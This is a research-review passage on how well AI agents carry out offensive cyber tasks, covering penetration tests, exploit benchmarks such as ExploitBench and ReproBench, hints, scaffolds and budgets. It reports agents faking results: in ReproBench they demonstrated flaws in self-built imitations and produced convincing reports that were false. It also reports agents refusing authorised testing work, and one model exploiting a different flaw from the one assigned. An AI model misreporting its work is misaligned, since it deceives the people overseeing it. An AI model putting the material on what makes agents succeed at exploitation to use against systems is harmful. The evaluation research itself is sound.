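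The low usage costs therefore leave out a large part of the expense, because a defender has to pay someone to check each report. An attacker can skip the written assessment and try the exploit, though failed attempts may attract attention.

The staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one correctly identified some aggressive behaviour as anomalous.

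### AI agents and professionals on a university network

AISI's exercise had no separate human team for comparison. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on the same live network. The network belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines, some reachable from the internet and some only through a private connection. Each tester received an account with a student's permissions.

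The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also tested several existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to subagents and a separate module checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten in the comparison.

Testers earned points for each vulnerability according to how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit and how serious it was, with a severity weight from 1 to 8. If they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, they lost a fifth of the exploit-difficulty points instead of gaining them all. These are some of the results:

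| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

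The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, but the ranking mostly doesn't depend on their formula. That version also ranks second by severity alone, and third by technical complexity or by number of valid findings.

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck during early reconnaissance. The refusals are weak evidence about the underlying models' skill, because ARTEMIS used some of the same models.

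The gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent was also larger on the university network than on Cybench, an easier set of capture-the-flag tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent.

#### False reports and missed flaws

The professionals were far more accurate than the agents. Of their 71 submissions, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of 22 for the two versions of ARTEMIS combined. In one false report, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

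ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool. In the main test, ARTEMIS missed that flaw and reported minor problems with the tool instead. But its reliance on text helped it exploit an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS varying hints about four flaws it had missed, with up to two hours for each level of hint. It found each flaw at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising a possible weakness, since it could usually do the technical work once told what to look for. That explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because they ran only one trial per flaw at each level.

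The study only partly measures end-to-end exploitation, because testers could score well by finding many separate flaws without combining them to reach a final goal. After finding a flaw, the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. A test with a single goal that took many steps to reach might have favoured the professionals more.

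#### Supervision and cost

The agents chose their own actions, but a researcher watched each session and could stop it, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. The staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The scores therefore don't show whether the agents, or the professionals, could have avoided being caught.

The study's often-quoted cost of $18 an hour applies to ARTEMIS with GPT-5, which outscored half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper version cost about $30 per valid finding, compared with about $66 for the better version, excluding the cost of having someone weed out the false reports.

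Ten people on one network are too few for a reliable ranking, and the professionals had much less time than the one or two weeks a penetration test usually takes. The study's models are also more than a year old. Codex with GPT-5 marked its work as finished in under 20 minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours, so current models would probably score much higher on the same network.

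## How much does information about the target change the result?

In a very small test, hints helped ARTEMIS find flaws it had missed on the university network. Liu and colleagues tested hints on a much larger scale in AgentCyberRange, published in June 2026. With more information about the target, the best of their six systems roughly doubled its success rate on web applications but still failed two-thirds of the time.

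### Three levels of information

The web track has 110 flaws across 15 applications. The researchers added 36 of these flaws. Of the other 74, 56 are one-days and 18 are zero-days that the researchers had reported to the developers. The network track has 156 machines across 8 ranges, and 113 of them are decoys that play no part in the attack. This track mainly covers what follows a break-in, but the agent first has to take over an exposed entry machine.

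The agent can attempt either track with three amounts of information:

| Level | Web application | Internal network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The application's address | The entry machine's address |
| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or the location of leaked passwords |

Level 2 gives the agent more information on the network track than on the web track. On the network track it is nearly a list of weaknesses, but the agent still has to use them in an order that leads from one machine to the next.

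Each of the six systems combined a model with a coding agent. They all had the same tools, the same prompts and a two-hour limit, and each made three attempts. These are the Level 0 results:

| Model | Web, average attempt | Web, any of three | Network, average attempt | Network, any of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
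| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network scores count individual machines, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% doesn't mean it completed nearly a third of the ranges. Opus 4.7's network scores leave out 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue.

### What the hints changed

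More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web track and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network track. Even with these hints, the model missed 67% of the web flaws and 54% of the network targets.

These ratios make the web track look much more sensitive to hints mostly because GPT-5.5 started from a lower score there. Without hints, it fell 83.9 percentage points short of a perfect score on the web track, and the hints recovered 16.9 of those points. On the network track, they recovered 14.6 of 68.3. The hints closed only about a fifth of the gap on each track, so most of GPT-5.5's failures must have had some other cause, at least in part.

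One such cause is inconsistency. Across three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the web flaws and compromised 43.9% of the network targets at least once. These rates are not far below its average for a single attempt with hints. Of the 31 web flaws it found this way, 14 turned up in only one attempt, so it could evidently find these without being told where they were, but not every time.

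The kind of hint also mattered. On the web track, most systems gained much more from learning which pages had flaws than from then learning the type of flaw. The first hint raised success rates by up to 21.8 points. On the network track, a map gave several systems little benefit, while learning the specific weaknesses at Level 2 helped more clearly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the map did little because the agents still had to work out which machines mattered and connect several steps.

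### The failures behind the scores

In most web failures, the agent never reached the part of the application that contained the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. This fits the large benefit from Level 1, which tells the agent where to look.

Agents on the network track spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and abandoned promising attack chains. In one case, they took over a machine but did not search it thoroughly enough to find the information that led to the next one. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, failed on the same case. Agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots (fake targets that reveal an intruder's presence) and left warnings in the logs.

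Telling an agent where a flaw is can't fix every failure. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 1,148 ranges by automatically linking known vulnerable programs into three-layer networks. Among attempts that compromised the entry machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the attack. The agents in these attempts had already found and exploited the first flaw, so their remaining problem was how to continue.

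To score 100% on the web test, an agent would have to find every flaw on the researchers' list, but an attacker may need only one. Over three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found at least one listed flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. Some of those flaws would not have given an attacker a foothold, but 12 out of 15 is still a more worrying figure than 16.1%.

Agents received no credit for real flaws outside the list, including a zero-day that GPT-5.5 discovered in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image-generation workflows. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch between the known flaws and what models found. In its main evaluation, models found only 58 of 228 known flaws, but the study also counted 125 distinct new defects. A defect qualified as new if the model could use it to crash an up-to-date version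 of Windows, so many of the 125 may be of little use to an attacker.

### The same flaws with and without a description

The hints on AgentCyberRange's web track fall well short of a full description of each flaw. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, tested what a full description is worth, using 72 known flaws in 12 open-source AI-agent projects. Their system has one part that searches the source code for a flaw and another that attacks a running copy of the software. They tested the two parts separately and together, with three runs of each:

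| Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Find the flaw in the source code | 71.8% |
| Exploit the flaw, given a description | 88.0% |
| Find and exploit the flaw without a description | 59.3% |

The description therefore raised the success rate by 28.7 percentage points. In the first run without it, the system failed on 29 flaws. It did not find 20 of them, and it found the other nine but could not exploit them.

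Liang and colleagues' description closed about 70% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with a fifth in AgentCyberRange. A likely reason is that their description gave the agent almost everything it needed, including the sensitive operation to reach and the objective of the attack. The agent also had the source code and only one flaw to deal with. In AgentCyberRange, the agent had to explore a whole application from the outside within 150 steps, and even the fullest web hint gave only the page and the type of flaw. A stronger model can't explain the difference, because Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.1-Codex, which is older than GPT-5.5.

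OpenAI's Codex, running the same model, succeeded on 38.4% of the flaws without a description, and on 46.3% when it had the same token budget as AgentXploit. Liang and colleagues did not test Codex with descriptions, so its results don't show how much descriptions would have helped.

The 59.3% average also depends heavily on one project, which supplied 22 of the 72 flaws. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded on 86.4% of those and on 48.0% of the rest.

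Because all the flaws were already public, the model might have memorised some of them during training. To check, the researchers renamed functions and variables, removed comments and moved files in the code for 20 of the flaws. The share that the system found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. The system therefore probably didn't rely mainly on familiar names, although it might still have recognised the structure of the code, which stayed the same.

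### From GPT-4 to models that need less help

Much of the early evidence that agents depend on vulnerability descriptions came from tests of GPT-4. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent 15 known flaws and five attempts at each. With the public descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) at least once. Without them, it exploited one (7%). A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions.

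Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. That is probably true, but it doesn't fully explain their result, because GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases without a description, and exploited only one of those five. Something in the descriptions, or something they led to, must also have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws.

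Security researcher Chris Rohlf told The Stack that the official database entries for the flaws linked to working exploits, and that the agent could search the web. He suggested that the description helped because it let GPT-4 look up an existing exploit and adapt it. The researchers had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have relied on memory for most of its successes, but it could still have found exploits through web search.

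The 7% result was also less of a fixed limit than it seemed. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (June 2024) tested several GPT-4 agents working together without descriptions. *xOffense* (2025) reports their success rate as 42% over five attempts and 18% on a single attempt. The 14 flaws tested were different from those in the earlier study, so the results aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4 clearly could exploit some real flaws without a description.

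Later results come from *CVE-Bench* (2025), a set of 40 known flaws in web applications that testers can run with or without the public description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best rates from March 2025 as 10.0% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, a difference of one flaw. The agents were so bad at exploiting these applications that knowing about the flaw hardly helped. Grading errors had inflated some early scores on this benchmark. An audit estimated that fixing the benchmark cut one of the best results with descriptions from about 57.5% to 12.5%.

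Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time on the same benchmark without being given a description or the source code. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, but that can't account for much of the improvement, because the model would have scored about 77% even if it had failed the other six every time. The result calls for caution mainly because OpenAI's experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward, and the benchmark had been public long enough that models might have seen its contents in training.

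GPT-5.3-Codex also needed less help than earlier models in one of OpenAI's simulated networks. It worked out a technical detail needed for the exploit, which testers had to give the earlier models before they could complete the scenario. OpenAI designed another scenario, which depended on a flaw from 2025, for a model with web access. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw without web access by experimenting with the target.

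On the CVE-Bench tasks, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly better than its predecessors. The same model found only 16.1% of the web flaws in AgentCyberRange, even though both tests withheld descriptions and source code. Scoring probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues note that CVE-Bench checks whether an attack had one of several harmful effects, regardless of which page the agent used. AgentCyberRange, their own test, gives credit only for specific flaws on specific pages, and each application has about seven. A model can therefore be good at breaking into applications and still miss most of their flaws.

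### Can attackers supply the information themselves?

A real attacker isn't limited to the information given in a Level 0 test. If a flaw is public, the attacker can give the agent the advisory or let the agent find it. On this view, the scores with hints are the ones that matter, because scores without hints understate the danger.

The objection is strong for one-days, because the fix can reveal the flaw even without an advisory. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether agents could identify and exploit flaws from compiled software patches, with and without a description of the flaw. Codex identified 45 of 50 flaws from the patch alone and 43 when it also had the description. It exploited 12 without the description and 10 with it. These small differences are probably due to chance, so the description added little or nothing to what Codex learned from the patch.

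Codex identified 90% of the flaws from the patch but exploited only 24%. Once it had identified a flaw, a better description could help little, because the hard part was writing the exploit. A description may still save time. In one of the benchmark's example cases, an attempt took 2.6 hours and cost $9.39 with the description, compared with 10.7 hours and $56.30 without it.

Attackers can often get the source code too. Liang and colleagues say their tests represent an authorised audit, not what a typical outside attacker can do. But the projects they tested are open-source, so anyone can download the code and run a private copy. Outsiders usually don't know how a particular organisation has set the software up.

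The objection is much weaker for the rest of AgentCyberRange's hints. Only 56 of its 110 web flaws are one-days, and some of those have no public exploit material. An attacker could not have read about the other 54 in an advisory when the researchers assembled the test. The network hints are even harder to get, because an outsider can't normally look up a map of a company's internal machines or where someone left a password. An attacker could get these from an insider or an earlier break-in, but otherwise the agent would have to discover them during the attack.

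A person who collects this information and passes it to the agent has done part of the attack. Success at Level 2 is therefore good evidence that the agent can help a well-informed attacker, but weaker evidence that it can carry out exploitation end to end. For attacks on unfamiliar, custom-built software or inside a network, Level 0 is more realistic.

The strongest models may depend less on such help than the systems in AgentCyberRange did. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access or a planted route, although the setup error gave them some access they would otherwise have had to gain. The best system with published results at all three of AgentCyberRange's levels is still GPT-5.5, which is older than both Astra models, so the benefit of hints to current models could be quite different.

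In AgentCyberRange, the agent must find the flaws in an application it is assigned. A criminal who doesn't care which organisation to attack can instead start with a well-documented flaw and look for organisations that haven't fixed it. For that attacker, the scores agents get when given a description of the flaw are more relevant, at least for the initial break-in.

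## How much do tools, computing budget and a prepared environment change the result?

An agent can have detailed information about a flaw and still fail to exploit it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents a description of each flaw, the source code, the fix, prepared copies of the target, standard debugging tools and unlimited use of a grader. Under the standard setup, none of the eight publicly available models managed to run arbitrary code on the target. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws.

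### A test that supplies almost everything

All 41 flaws are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 per flaw to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the deployed version.

For every flaw, the agent received nine builds of the engine, five with the flaw and four with the fix. It could alter and rebuild the source code to study it, but the grader ran each submission on untouched copies. The only important thing the agent lacked was a working example of an attack. Someone starting from nothing would have to find the right version of the software, compile it and set up the tools before doing any of the work that ExploitBench measures.

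Most earlier tests gave a single pass or fail, often for making the program crash. Lee and Brumley wanted to see where each model stopped, so they split the work into 16 stages in five tiers: coverage, bug triggering, engine-specific primitives, general-purpose primitives, and control-flow hijack and code execution. A primitive is a limited ability an attacker can build on. Engine-specific primitives work only inside V8's sandbox, which isolates part of the program's memory, while general-purpose ones reach beyond it.

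Software checks each stage without an AI judge, and a submission has to work in three rounds with randomised conditions. Agents can pass different stages with different submissions, so a model that reaches the fourth tier hasn't necessarily combined its primitives into one attack.

The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only code execution, the final stage of the top tier:

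| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Engine-specific | General-purpose | Code execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
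| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage means only that the submission reached the flawed code, which is easy when the fix shows where that code is. Four of the eight public models triggered the flaw in fewer than half of the cases, even with all this help, so Lee and Brumley's description of crashes as routine for the public models overstates how well those four did.

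The sandbox stopped almost every public model that reached it. Mythos Preview got past it on 21 flaws and achieved code execution on 18 of those. On a typical flaw among the 18, it succeeded in two of three runs. Its runs cost an average of $204 each, or about $1,400 per exploited flaw when failed runs are included.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and that Lee and Brumley then verified the results. They compare code execution in V8 to taking control of an entire browser tab. An attacker would have more to do to control the rest of the computer. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of making an exploit deployable, such as getting it to evade security software or to work when the target's exact version is uncertain.

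### Coaching and the developer's own tool

Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench in three ways to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. In the standard version, which produced the results above, a uniform runner gave every model the same instructions and tools and never intervened. A second version added coaching, with automatic messages that reminded the model of its budget or asked it to continue if it stopped early. For GPT-5.5 alone, they also replaced the runner with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool:

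| GPT-5.5's setup | Triggering | Engine-specific | General-purpose | Code execution | Mean cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform runner | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Lee and Brumley call the benefit of Codex small because it added only one stage on one flaw. This is true for code execution, which GPT-5.5 had already come within one stage of reaching on the same flaw without Codex. The effect was considerable at earlier stages, where GPT-5.5 with Codex built an engine-specific primitive on about 50% more flaws, at a fifth of the cost. The only other model to reach code execution also used a proprietary scaffold, and Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, counted two flaws for it rather than one.

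Changing the model mattered more than changing the tools. With the plain runner, Mythos Preview built engine-specific primitives on 35 flaws, compared with 22 for GPT-5.5 in its best setup.

Coaching did not help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8 at the engine-specific tier, and from 40 to 29 at coverage, which should have been almost automatic. It declined partly because failures in the connection to the model, which cut runs short, became about three times as common. The decline is therefore weaker evidence of how Gemini responds to coaching than it first appears.

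Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws with coaching and 18 without it, a difference that looks like chance. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws across the two versions, so 13 must appear in both lists, with five only in the uncoached runs and three only in the coached ones. A model that succeeds on somewhat different flaws in each set of runs could easily score two lower by chance. The combined figure also comes from six runs per flaw instead of three, so the increase from 18 to 21 shouldn't be credited to coaching.

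### Turn limits and later models

Each run on ExploitBench could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one tool use. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a time limit would penalise models whose providers respond slowly, and a spending limit would penalise models that cost more per token. They note that in ExploitGym, where models had two hours, some completed about eight times as many turns as others.

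But turns aren't equal either. Lee and Brumley found that the amount of text a model writes per turn varied about threefold. A model that thinks at length before each action can do more work in 300 turns than one that takes small steps.

Lee and Brumley think the public models' reasoning held them back more than the turn budget did, since the unsuccessful runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. That is a good argument for the models they tested. They add that each step up the ladder took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures show a much smaller increase. Mythos Preview averaged 139 turns to reach its first engine-specific primitive and 206 to reach its first general-purpose one. A somewhat slower model could therefore hit the 300-turn limit while still making progress.

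This seems to have happened to a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the company's newer set of 20 V8 flaws, which became public between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit, which ordinary customers don't face, and reports that Sol scored 11.5%, about twice as high, at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. That increase closed less than a fifth of the gap to Astra, so most of Astra's lead probably came from the model itself.

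When OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on ExploitGym, it removed a six-hour time limit and noted that this made little difference because both models were fast enough. Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

On the original 41 flaws, Astra scored 100%, Sol 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 70%. According to OpenAI, the score for each flaw is the share of the 16 stages that the model reached across five attempts, and code execution earns all 16. A model that reached eight stages on every flaw would therefore score 50% without ever achieving code execution. Sol's 78.5% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41 (44%), which counts only code execution and comes from three attempts per flaw.

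A score of 100% is easier to interpret because it requires code execution at least once on every flaw. Astra therefore did far better than any model had in May, when even Mythos Preview failed on more than half the flaws.

Astra's perfect score includes one task in which it could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different known flaw in the same version of V8 and used that. This would serve an attacker just as well, but it isn't the skill the task was meant to measure. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in two-hour attempts on ExploitGym, but only 157 came from exploiting the intended flaw, which is the only method the benchmark accepts.

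Astra also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The model may now be good enough at these tasks to need little reasoning, but it could also be recalling how people exploited old flaws.

The newer set is a better guide to what Astra can do with unfamiliar flaws, but the fall from 100% to 39.0% shouldn't be attributed entirely to memory. The newer test gives credit only for code execution, not for the earlier stages, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions.

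### Agents that have to build the environment

ExploitBench starts once someone has prepared the target. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents could do that preparation themselves. They received only the official identifier of a known flaw in a router, camera or similar device. The agent had to read about the flaw, download the device's firmware (its built-in software), unpack it, find the faulty program, get that program running without the device, and trigger the flaw.

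Five models attempted 30 flaws three times each, or 450 runs in all. All had the same scaffold and standard tools for unpacking, analysing and emulating firmware. A model was counted as successful on a flaw if any of its three runs worked. By that measure, 8 of the 150 combinations of flaw and model were successes, or 5.3%. GLM-5.2 had five of them, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had one each, and MiMo-V2.5 had none.

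The eight successes involved only five flaws, and no model reproduced the other 25. Of the 16 successful runs, six were on a device whose processor used the same instruction set as the test machine, so the firmware's program could run directly. Another six were on a product whose whole operating system the agents could start in an emulator. Most of the successful runs therefore came where the environment was relatively easy to recreate. GLM-5.2 also succeeded four times by running other devices' programs under emulation, so He and colleagues go too far in concluding that agents can succeed only on devices with a matching processor.

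#### Simulated flaws

In the most common failure, which occurred in 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote its own imitation of the vulnerable program and demonstrated the flaw in the imitation. These runs often produced valid-looking crash records and a convincing report. He et al. gave them no credit for running the program or triggering the flaw, because the agent had never touched the real firmware.

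Sometimes the agent barely tried to get the real software. For one flaw in Xiaomi devices, the firmware was available from the manufacturer's download server, but the agent checked in only one of 15 runs. In the other 14, it assumed that it couldn't get the firmware and built an imitation instead.

The type of flaw also seemed to matter. Agents obtained the firmware in 73% of runs on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. On flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a program's input, half of the runs stalled after gathering information. He and colleagues suggest that agents gave up on the real firmware more readily in these cases because a short script is enough to imitate the flaw. This is plausible, but there were ten flaws of each type, so a few devices with dead download links could have strongly affected the results.

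Failures of this kind depend partly on persistence. GLM-5.2 did best on ReproBench mainly because it kept looking for the firmware and had better fallback plans. GPT-5.5 did much worse, although it had clearly beaten GLM 5.1, an earlier version of GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench. The ability to write exploits doesn't seem to guarantee that a model will do the tedious preparation first.

#### Is the environment the main obstacle?

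The difference between 5.3% on ReproBench and 100% on ExploitBench is not a reliable measure of how much preparation helps, because the strongest models on ExploitBench were not tested on ReproBench and the targets have little in common. ReproBench uses router firmware, which is often obscure and closely tied to its hardware, while ExploitBench uses V8, which is heavily protected but has public source code and extensive documentation. The goals also differ, since ReproBench only requires the agent to trigger the flaw, which corresponds roughly to the second of ExploitBench's five tiers.

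Comparing only GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models tested on both benchmarks, is somewhat fairer. On ExploitBench, with three runs per flaw, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of 41 flaws and Sonnet triggered 21. On ReproBench, each succeeded on 1 of 30. The gap is so wide that the lack of a prepared environment probably explains a good part of it, but the benchmarks' different targets make it impossible to say how much.

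The results within ReproBench are more persuasive because the targets stay the same. In each model's best run on each flaw, agents averaged 13.9 out of 15 points for gathering information but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the vulnerable program to run. Most attempts failed before the agent had a real program to attack. In 11 of the 150 combinations of flaw and model, the agent earned nearly full marks for getting the program to run, and in 8 of those 11 it also triggered the flaw. These were presumably the easier cases, so the ratio might not hold for the rest.

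He and his colleagues used an AI system to score the runs, and they acknowledge that its judgements can vary. They tested only one scaffold, and a different one might change both the success rate and how often agents resort to imitations.

The environment may be less of an obstacle for a real attacker than these results suggest. An attacker can buy the router, or set up the emulator once and let the agent work from there. The low success rate is a better measure of what the agents can do alone than of what they could do with someone who prepares the target.

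### Token budgets and time horizons

ExploitBench and ReproBench each use one kind of target. AISI has studied the effect of computing budget on a wider set of isolated tasks, including reverse engineering (working out how a program functions) and attacks on web applications. It summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Length means the time a human expert would need, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in minutes.

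To calculate a horizon, AISI assigns a human completion time to every task. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses the change in a model's success rate with task length to find the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expected its success rate to fall below 80% on longer tasks, though it may still have completed some of them. A 50% threshold would give the same model a longer horizon because it allows more failures.

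All of these estimates assume a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the maximum AISI allows on its simulated networks. The institute knows this cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap partly to compare new models with old ones, and partly because it couldn't calculate horizons for the best models without it.

The cap makes a model fail enough tasks for AISI to estimate its horizon, the point where success drops to 80%. If a model solves nearly everything up to the longest task, at 12 hours, AISI can tell only that its horizon is long.

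The computing budget can determine whether a model succeeds. Under a budget cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, so its earlier failures on that task came from the budget rather than a lack of skill.

Mythos Preview had a perfect record on those six tasks even with the cap. AISI's estimates for both models therefore have very wide margins at the upper end, and the cap no longer works well for models this strong. Longer tasks would be a better solution than an even lower cap, which would increasingly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

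#### What the cap does to the trend

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Its November 2025 estimate had been a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-time jump.

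The estimated doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The evidence from the longest tasks is weaker, because there are only six of them and few people have completed them under timed conditions.

Using the same token cap for every model makes the trend more consistent but doesn't remove the effect of budget. AISI found that recent models gain more from additional tokens than older ones on its simulated networks. If that also holds for the isolated tasks, the cap hides more of recent models' ability than of older models', and recent models have improved faster than the measured trend suggests. Some of the measured improvement could also come from models using fewer tokens for the same work, which makes attacks cheaper but doesn't necessarily make new ones possible.

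AISI also uses a simple scaffold for these tasks and says that this lowers success rates further. The horizons are best read as a consistent measure of progress, and are a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from the same models.

### Scaffolds for attacks on whole networks

A scaffold can matter more on a network than on an isolated task, as ARTEMIS's lead over CyAgent on the university network showed. But the models of 2025 often failed on networks even with scaffolds built for security work. The 2025 study *Incalmo*, which Lee and Brumley cite, tested attacks that spread across several machines. It found that existing open-source systems such as PentestGPT could not carry them out, even with then-recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

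That finding no longer holds for newer models. Mythos Preview has completed The Last Ones, and the Astra models have succeeded on Zero Energy. AISI used different networks from the Incalmo study, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the test setup. But a model that can make a missing tool, as the Astra models did, depends less on what the tester supplies.

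## Why do long attack attempts fail?

A model can be good at every part of a long attack and still usually fail to complete it. Suppose an attack has n steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of completing the whole attack is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, a model would complete a 10-step attack 60% of the time, but a 32-step attack only 19%.

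The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each step had the same independent chance of success, Mythos Preview's 30% completion rate in April would correspond to a 96.3% success rate per step, and the newer version's 60% to 98.4%. Under this assumption, completions doubled because the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. A tester looking at single steps would need hundreds of trials to detect such a small difference.

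*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps, H = ln(s)/ln(p), that a model completes with success rate s. A model that is 96.3% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 18 steps, and raising its reliability to 98.4% increases that to 43 steps. Progress that looks minor on short tasks can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

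AISI's step counts allow a rough check of the formula. If every attempt ended at the first failed step, a model with a 96.3% success rate per step would complete about 18 steps on average, and about 12 in its unsuccessful attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall and about 18 in its unsuccessful attempts. It seems to have failed later than the formula predicts, perhaps because the hardest steps came late, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

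### What the formula leaves out

Steps differ in difficulty, so one hard step may cause most of the failures. Agents can also retry a step or find another route to the goal. The 96.3% is therefore best read as how often the model eventually gets past a step, which may be much higher than the success rate of its individual commands.

Failures are also correlated. An agent that misidentifies a machine early on may waste every later step that relies on that identification, and may repeat the mistake on the next attempt. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis of tests by the research organisation METR, in which models attempted the same tasks several times. The attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

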